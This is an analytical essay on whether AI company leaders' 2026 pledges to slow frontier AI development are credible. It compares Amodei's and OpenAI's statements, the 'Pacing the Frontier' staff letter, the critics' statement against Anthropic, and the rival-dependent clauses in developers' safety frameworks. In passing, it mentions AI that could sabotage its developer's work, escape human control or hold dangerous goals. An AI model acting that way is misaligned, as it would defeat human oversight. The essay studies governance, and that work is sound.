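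1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

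Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order. In the plan, the slowing starts only with the second step, which needs other companies, although his statement that "We must slow the pace" sounds like a promise from Anthropic. He also wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That would appeal equally to a sincere developer and to a market leader hoping to stay in front.

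Amodei claims that democracies can slow down by themselves only by as much as their lead over China, but he also hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. If the lead is only a few months, democracies cannot gain that much time alone without falling behind, so the plan needs either China's agreement or a longer lead. Export controls could lengthen the lead, which helps explain why he keeps returning to chips.

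Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks the ceiling is too low. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that America's real advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months of research, and that research speed depends increasingly on computing power as AI does more of the work. The United States might then lose little or no speed overall by pacing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the slowdown has to be far longer than any American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small will take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement.

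According to Berkowitz, the replies to Amodei's essay came within nine hours. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though "the details need working through". Berkowitz noted that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter.

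The press made these posts sound more definite than they were. *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) said three chief executives were calling for "a global slowdown". A global agreement was the third and least certain of Amodei's steps, and neither Musk nor Altman mentioned it in those posts. Musk's three words could refer to the whole plan or only to the diagnosis. Hassabis approved of the direction but did not commit to anything else, and by then someone else was running Google DeepMind's daily operations.

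Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a longer reply from Altman. He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. He warned against losing control of powerful systems and against concentrating the power of AI in a few entities. A slowdown may reduce the first danger while increasing the second, because a few companies and governments would probably set its terms.

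### The November essays

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published again on 30 November. In his second essay, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first objection is a prediction about what other people will do and would no longer hold if they agreed to pause, but the second would still apply.

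Amodei gives three reasons to continue developing AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do, so he would still have two reasons to continue if China verifiably stopped. He therefore supports pacing conditionally and opposes a pause, at least for now. Hassabis, by contrast, said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if everyone took part.

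Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause is compatible with Amodei's view if the company wants a pause mechanism that works but does not want to use it yet. The July statement, which he signed, called for that kind of mechanism.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be a credible signal because a country that meant to race would not want to give up the time.

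Amodei's promise that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible does not depend on what rivals do. It also fits his reasons for building AI. If nobody could build AI safely, a careful developer would have no advantage over a careless one, and staying in the race would no longer help. The promise's weakness is that it depends on what the company believes. Amodei has not named a test result or an accident that would change his mind, and someone running a business may be slow to conclude that its product cannot be made safe.

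Altman and Brockman wrote in a post that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. That comparison leaves out the case in which OpenAI holds back and a less careful rival builds superintelligence instead. Taken literally, the statement means they would hold back in that case too. Elsewhere in the post, according to Constantin, they argued that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules, which is an argument for a conditional slowdown.

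The word "surrenders" also makes Altman and Brockman's promise easier to keep, because no developer plans to surrender control, but a company could lose it gradually, with each step looking manageable at the time. Their most concrete suggestion on this point is to base the first capability threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They propose perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. They state their preference for never building superintelligence separately from the plan for thresholds, and only the plan needs other companies to join.

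| Statement | Who must join | What counts as joining | What the speaker offers | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at Davos, January | Every company and country | Not stated | To advocate a pause | Not stated |
| Amodei at Davos, January | China, unless the US stops selling it chips | An enforceable agreement | A slower timeline | The US government |
| Pachocki, September | Nobody at first | Shared safety standards, later | A hope that developers will slow down | Any developer |
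| Amodei's three steps, September | Developers in democracies, then governments | Common limits, with evaluators checking | Slower growth in capabilities | Anthropic, by admitting evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds, November | AI developers generally | Shared limits | To show safeguards before crossing each threshold | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's "rather never build", November | Nobody | Does not apply | Not to build superintelligence if that means losing control | OpenAI |
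| Amodei's "would stop", November | Nobody | Does not apply | To stop | Anthropic, if it loses faith in safe AI |

The two largest offers don't depend on anyone else, but both apply only if the speaker judges that something has gone badly wrong. The offers to slow down in ordinary conditions depend on other people, except for Pachocki's, which is only a hope.

### Leaders who argue for carrying on

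Amodei rejects a pause more bluntly than anyone else in these statements, although he wants to slow down. Altman and Brockman want limits, but they also write in OpenAI's post that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They treat this as the commercial view of AI, alongside national and human ones, and it remains a reason for several developers to keep advancing even under shared rules.

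Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a different case for continuing. On 28 July, the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments control AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He was arguing about who should have the technology, not how fast it should improve, so he did not directly refuse to slow down. But his argument counts against any slowdown managed by a few companies and governments. A promise that rivals would join does not answer this objection, because a more complete agreement would give that small group more power. Meta's leaders do not all seem to draw the same conclusion, since its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement.

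That September, the argument that slowing down helps China came mainly from people around the administration. On the day Amodei's essay was published, David Sacks and other prominent people in Silicon Valley said that adversaries without such qualms would catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument, but he and Sacks disagree about whether the American lead leaves any time to spare.

### The case for staying at the front

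Amodei's explanation for building AI he considers dangerous starts with what would happen if a careful company refused. He argues that humanity would either go without the benefits of powerful AI or get the technology from authoritarian powers. A domestic version of the argument is that if Alder dropped out, its customers, chips and researchers would go to less careful American rivals.

The argument assumes that Alder's replacement would be less careful, that it would arrive about as soon as Alder would have, and that Alder's care makes a real difference to the outcome. The second assumption is doubtful for a company near the front, because its models give other developers a reason to hurry. Suppose the industry would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months without Alder and in 20 months with it. Alder's presence then does good only if its influence on safety is worth more than the four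 months of research the whole field loses.

An extra competitor can also do harm by making the others less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent when the teams are fully hostile and do not know anyone's capability. All the teams in the model are alike, though, so it does not cover an unusually careful newcomer.

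Any founder can use the replacement argument, and each is likely to think well of their own company. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence, recalls that warnings about superintelligence briefly alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build such a system himself. If five developers each believe that the other four are more reckless, at most one of them can be right, but all five will stay in the race.

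The replacement argument is also weaker against slowing down than against quitting. A developer that delays its next model by two months still has its staff, customers and influence. The argument would rule out a delay only if falling slightly behind reduced a developer's influence nearly as much as quitting.

Amodei's second argument, the "race to the top", is that a leading company can improve other companies' practices in several ways. He says other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, its detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry, and good practices attract staff whom competitors also want. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes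 apply similar pressure.

This is a believable account of how some practices spread, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience as an employer. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that it can give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the strategy also speeds up the race. Amodei admits this but says that leading gives the company more power to raise other companies' standards. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company that can set an example from second place does not need to be first. The case for staying in the lead then depends on how much influence a company loses by falling back one place, which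 neither man measures.

Mowshowitz adds that Amodei's case rests on a belief that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument. If Mowshowitz is right, a race to the top could end badly even if every developer matched Anthropic.

Some practices also spread more easily than others. Since September, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord with AI companies advocated similar steps across the industry. This may be an example of the race to the top, though the accord could have other causes. A company gives up far less by working with evaluators than by slowing model development. A slowdown might also make recruiting harder, because many researchers want to use the most capable models. But others, like Jacob Coxon, leave because their employer is racing, so a slower company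 might attract some of them.

### Reading the statements as evidence

The timing of the September statements makes them hard to interpret. Leaders had good reason to be more worried after the summer's accidents, but they also had good political reasons to sound worried. Berkowitz observed that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. He wrote that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The Davos remarks are harder to explain as a reaction to the accidents or the politics because they came earlier, although Hassabis gave up nothing by agreeing with a hypothetical question.

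Critics have looked for something that lab leaders would have to give up. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released the same day as the essay that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Neither decision is a good test of willingness to slow down, because a company can delay a model or race whether it is listed or private. However, an IPO creates shareholders who may resent a delay, which could make a future promise to slow down harder to keep.

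Goertzel makes a more serious charge when he describes the call as "precalculatedly abortive", meaning that Amodei designed it to fail. A leader could gain goodwill by offering to slow down on terms that nobody would meet. The charge fits the third step best, because Amodei doubts how far authoritarian governments will cooperate. It does not fit the first step, which Anthropic has started without waiting for anyone. It partly fits the second, because the companies can do some of that step now but need legal help for the rest.

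Since 12 September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have each known that the other three are willing to voice concern in public about the pace of AI development. Askell and colleagues thought companies might need to know this before cooperating. Any of the four may be lying, but none can now say that the others have never shown an interest. This makes Grace's question from April harder to avoid. OpenAI or Anthropic could test the other by putting a number on the limits it has proposed.

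## Open letters and surveys

More than a thousand staff at the leading AI companies also took a public position on the race by signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Their signatures are evidence about what the industry's staff believe, but the statement's wording and the way signatures were collected limit what anyone can infer from them.

### What the July statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, its signers want the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

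The signatories do not ask any employer to slow down now. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that a person could agree with every sentence of the letter and still want every company to continue at full speed for another year. Some of the press missed this. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented a request for the means of slowing down as a request to slow down.

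The signers say their companies keep going because of competitive pressure. They are in a good position to know, but the explanation is also comfortable for them because it doesn't blame their employers. It is milder than Leo Gao's comment that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, because a company under pressure might still decide to stop and accept the consequences.

The list had 1,134 names when it appeared on 28 July and 1,171 soon afterwards. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Amodei is the only chief executive among the twenty names the organisers put first. The others include the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google; and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta.

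### What the signers meant by it

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left public comments, and their views vary widely. Gao thinks survival depends on slowing the race together. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised during a crisis.

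They also differ about who has to take part. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its edge and "avoid slowing development while competitors continue to advance". Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that the real danger is an arms race with China. Michael Thiessen of Google, by contrast, says China has shown a desire to collaborate. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic says, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

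Some signers use the word "slow" in an unusual sense. Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down does not mean reducing the pace of research and development. She wants the industry to direct more of its capabilities towards safety research instead. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, supports international work on the idea but says it needs to be defined much more clearly.

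Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explains how the letter attracted so many signers. Its drafters asked for groundwork and left the decision to act for later, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the worst dangers. He considers the response strong evidence that support is greater than people had thought. The response is strong evidence of support for building the tools, but it does not show how many signers would accept a slowdown this year, because the drafters made the letter easy to sign by leaving out the questions on which the signers disagree.

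### Who signed, and who did not

The signers were self-selected and were spread very unevenly across the four largest employers on the list. The numbers below come from a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on 28 July, and the companies' responses come from Stan and ABC7.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Endorsed the statement |
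| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Did not immediately reply to reporters |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Declined to comment |
| Others | 18 | 2% | |

Even at Anthropic, the signers were a minority. The company had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), so 533 signatures amount to roughly a tenth of the staff, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in July. The others may have disagreed, agreed without signing, or never seen the statement, so the list alone shows only that support at Anthropic was somewhere between about 11 and 100 per cent.

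A letter that nearly everyone signs leaves few non-signers whose views are unknown, but it makes those few conspicuous. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. Some of them may have signed to avoid standing out.

Three-quarters of the July signers worked for the two companies that endorsed the statement. The endorsements may have made signing feel safe, or even expected. These companies may also employ more people who worry about AI, and may have endorsed the statement partly because their staff already agreed with it. Either way, a signature from Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, is weaker evidence of independent judgement than one from Meta, which would not comment. But Meta's chief scientist also signed, so employees who signed there were not defying all of their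 management.

Speaking out against an employer is much riskier. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic staff to build safeguards and then lost interest in the work. When some employees protested, the companies eliminated their teams in reorganisations. The July signers ran less risk of this because they blamed competition, and 267 of them withheld their names.

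Critics suspected the signers of wanting regulations that favour their employers, or of advertising how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He is probably right about his acquaintances, since it would be odd for so many engineers to fake a concern that earned them nothing individually. But signing did not oblige anyone to refuse work, give up pay or support a delay at their own company, so a signer could sincerely want a tool to exist without yet knowing whether they would use it.

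Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who disagreed publicly about Anthropic in September, had both signed the statement in July. Coxon had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, Fortune reported, and his resignation is evidence that his concern was sincere, because it meant giving up his job. Hubinger's decision to stay does not show that he was insincere, since someone who works on alignment may reasonably think that leaving would make matters worse. Their signatures did not reveal the disagreement because the statement did not address what one company should do while the others race.

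### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

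*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center supported this by charging that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Some of these charges are stronger evidence than others that a conditional supporter is insincere. A company can warn about the race while taking part in it and still support a conditional slowdown. It can also do so after dropping a promise to pause alone, though people who joined or trusted the company because of that promise have good reason to feel misled. Lobbying against a law that would restrain every developer is much harder to reconcile with wanting everyone to slow down. How damaging that charge is depends on what the bills required and what Anthropic tried to change.

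The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. Most of the prominent signers do not work for AI companies, so they did not face the pressure that Anthropic's own staff might feel. They also had little to lose by signing, and a mathematician has no special knowledge of how Anthropic is run. A few have business interests in the field. For example, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

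The signatories disagree about whether to slow AI development, so their signatures should not be counted as support for a slowdown. The heads of several groups that campaign for a pause signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, acknowledges that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Even if one of them wants Anthropic to stop and another wants many more companies to race, they can agree that a company should not assume its own dominance would be good for the world.

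Ten days after the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remains true to that vision. This is the "race to the top" argument. Anthropic had given a more specific answer in September, when Coxon resigned. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

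Coxon's account of his former colleagues is more generous than the November statement in one respect. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying that they understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly". He accuses them of bad judgement, while the November signers also accuse the company of using safety as a brand. Evidence that Anthropic's staff are sincere would help to answer the accusation about branding, but not the one about judgement. On the day of the share sale, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. A general ban would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the protesters' demand does not show whether they would support Anthropic slowing down alone.

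### What a survey would need to ask

A survey can correct some of the weaknesses of these open letters. Pollsters can choose people at random, follow up with those who do not reply, and keep responses confidential from employers. They can also ask separately about a slowdown by one company and a slowdown by all of them, which neither open letter did.

The wording of the questions makes a great difference. Imagine 100 employees of a frontier developer, of whom 20 want it to slow down whatever its rivals do, 40 only if its rivals do too, and 15 only under a binding law. The remaining 25 do not want it to slow at all. If they answer consistently, the same 100 people produce very different headlines:

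| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Should your employer slow down even if its rivals do not? | 20 |
| Should your employer slow down if its rivals do, without a law? | 60 |
| Should a law make every frontier developer slow down? | 75 |
| Should AI development slow down? | Anywhere from 20 to 75 |

The last question has no single answer because respondents must guess who would slow down and what everyone else would do. "Is AI moving too fast?" is even vaguer, because someone like Atwood could say yes and want more safety research without slower development.

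A better question would describe a particular choice: "Your company could delay its next large training run by six months. Its two closest rivals will go ahead as planned. Should it delay?" In a second version, outside inspectors would have confirmed the same delay at both rivals, and nothing else would change. Pollsters would give each version to a different random half of the sample, so that no one could adjust a second answer to match the first. They could ask the general public whether the United States should slow down, with and without a matching slowdown in China.

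Staff could also state the minimum probability of rivals following at which they would support going first. This would measure the confidence threshold from the assurance game. A credible announcement might persuade someone who answers 50 per cent, while someone who answers 99 per cent is close to demanding a law. Staff could also say whether they would still support going first if it meant losing, for example, a fifth of the value of their shares. They could give these answers without having to act on them, but the answers would at least show which people withdraw their support once they have to consider a financial loss.

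Pollsters could also ask employees to guess how their colleagues had answered. If 60 per cent would support a joint delay but most people guessed 20, many supporters may be keeping quiet because they think they are alone. A public list of names can help correct that mistake. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, said he hoped the July statement would make coordination possible by showing people at the various companies, and in both China and the United States, that the others want to slow down too.

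## What companies put in writing

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. It usually names a condition and the company's response to it, so outsiders can compare the text with later conduct, which is hard to do with a post or an interview. These policies concern safeguards, such as security against model theft or filters that block requests for help with weapons, and few mention speed. A policy commits a company to slowing down only if it includes a promise to wait until the safeguards are ready.

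### From the charter to Seoul

OpenAI made the most generous written offer to a rival in its 2018 charter, published when it was still a non-profit. The charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

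The pledge in OpenAI's charter goes beyond slowing down, because OpenAI would be helping a competitor to win. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful and close enough to qualify. If Amodei's Davos forecast of one or two years is right, Anthropic may already meet the charter's suggested timing, but OpenAI would still have to accept that Anthropic was ahead and that its values were sound. Two companies that each thought they were level with the other could compete to the end without breaking such a pledge.

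Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures.

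Whether Anthropic had to pause depended on its own models and safeguards, with an exception for emergencies. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

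The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain no such exception. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. As written, this is a unilateral commitment to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a company about to break its promise could raise them.

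### When a rival's carelessness loosens a promise

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

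OpenAI attached several conditions to this. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The second condition should be hard to meet if OpenAI has far more users than the rival, because many more people could then misuse a loosely guarded model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, so the company itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

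Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted something similar. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. Google could use that caveat to justify delaying a safeguard until other developers had it, or dropping one because they did not.

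Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophes on its list if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model was not uniquely dangerous. xAI's August 2025 framework relies on test scores, such as a maximum rate of dishonest answers. It also provides for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, though this would not necessarily slow the training of its successor.

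| Text | Trigger | Promised action | Role of rivals | Who decides | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help | A rival's success starts the duty | OpenAI | OpenAI can amend it |
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Pause | Exception for emergencies, widened in 2024 | Anthropic | Its board approves changes |
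| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk exceeds the company's own threshold | Do not develop or deploy | None | Each company | Each company can move its thresholds |
| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Add safeguards | Adoption may depend on others | Google's internal councils | Google can revise it |
| Meta framework, February 2025 | A model uniquely enables a catastrophe | Stop development | Rival models can make Meta's less "unique" | Meta's leadership | Meta can revise it |
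| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Add safeguards, or halt at Critical | A careless rival permits looser safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI can revise it |

### Starting restraint and ending it

The promises "we slow if they slow" and "we may relax if they do not" have different effects when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is usually the case. If every company could see what the others were doing, the two promises would have much the same effect.

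Suppose Cedar is equally likely to be slowing or racing, and Alder can prove which in 40 per cent of cases. If Alder slows only when it has proof that Cedar has slowed, it slows in 20 per cent of cases. If it slows unless it has proof that Cedar is racing, it slows in 80 per cent. If Alder could always prove which, both figures would be 50 per cent. A company that cannot tell what its rival is doing will therefore race if its policy requires proof before slowing, but slow if its policy requires proof before racing.

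The default also determines what happens when both companies adopt the same rule. If Alder and Cedar each wait for proof that the other has slowed, neither will slow down. Both can hold back from the start, and keep doing so, if each races only once it has proof that the other is racing.

In practice, the second rule is less protective than the example suggests. Carelessness is easier to prove than restraint, because a company releases a model without safeguards in public but holds one back in private. A single careless developer can also free all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far it can relax, but the least careful company sets that limit. If Alder had relaxed to just above that level, Cedar could point to Alder and do the same.

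These clauses also allow a company to relax its safeguards but don't require it to. If a rival released a dangerous system, OpenAI could still keep all its safeguards. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a company wants the clause only for a true emergency or expects to use it.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Most press coverage was about the promise it had removed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule was a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt training past a set level of capability if it was not sure the model would be safe.

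Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the two lists widens as models become more dangerous. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the industry standard for AI that could help a person with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could sabotage its developer's work. Its commitment is weakest for AI that could automate research, which could lead to the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei most. The industry standard for such AI is far stricter. A developer would have to argue convincingly that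 even a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive could not bypass the controls, and that the models had no dangerous goals. Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, and that it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors:

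| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
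| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second row comes closest to "we slow if they slow" of any current framework described here. It specifies which competitors count, what they must have done and what Anthropic will then do. But competitors can meet the condition by being careful, without slowing down. If every rival raced ahead with excellent safeguards, Anthropic would have to match the safeguards but could race ahead too.

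The policy in the first row starts to apply when there is "clear evidence" of a lead, but stops as soon as Anthropic no longer believes there is one. If Alder had adopted this policy, it could resume at once on a rumour that Cedar was catching up, but would not have to delay on a rumour that Cedar had fallen behind.

There is a large gap between the first two rows. Suppose Alder is two months ahead of Cedar and has four serious rivals, one of them careless. Alder has no secure lead and its rivals are not all careful, so it need not delay. The industry was probably in something like this position throughout 2026. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in such cases, even though the appendix did not require it. This sentence allows steps like Anthropic's November delay to its next training run, but does not require them. Anthropic described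 the April changes as mostly clarifications.

The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead required either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the overall pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to speed up further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the combined improvement would be ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it roughly 81-fold in the same time.

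Under the second test, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress constant. So Amodei can believe that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry without triggering either commitment.

### Who can let Anthropic off

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk but Anthropic's own models add relatively little to it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic must then also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to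 encourage regulation. This makes it harder for the company to use worse rivals as an excuse, although the people applying the rules are still deciding whether their own company should stop.

The policy itself is easier to change. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It revised the policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

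Some of those changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. In February Anthropic promised to share complete, unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff, but by July the promise covered at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. These may be good reasons, but rivals can't rely much on a commitment that a company can narrow within five months.

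### Did Anthropic drop the promise because it was about to bind?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one careful company paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

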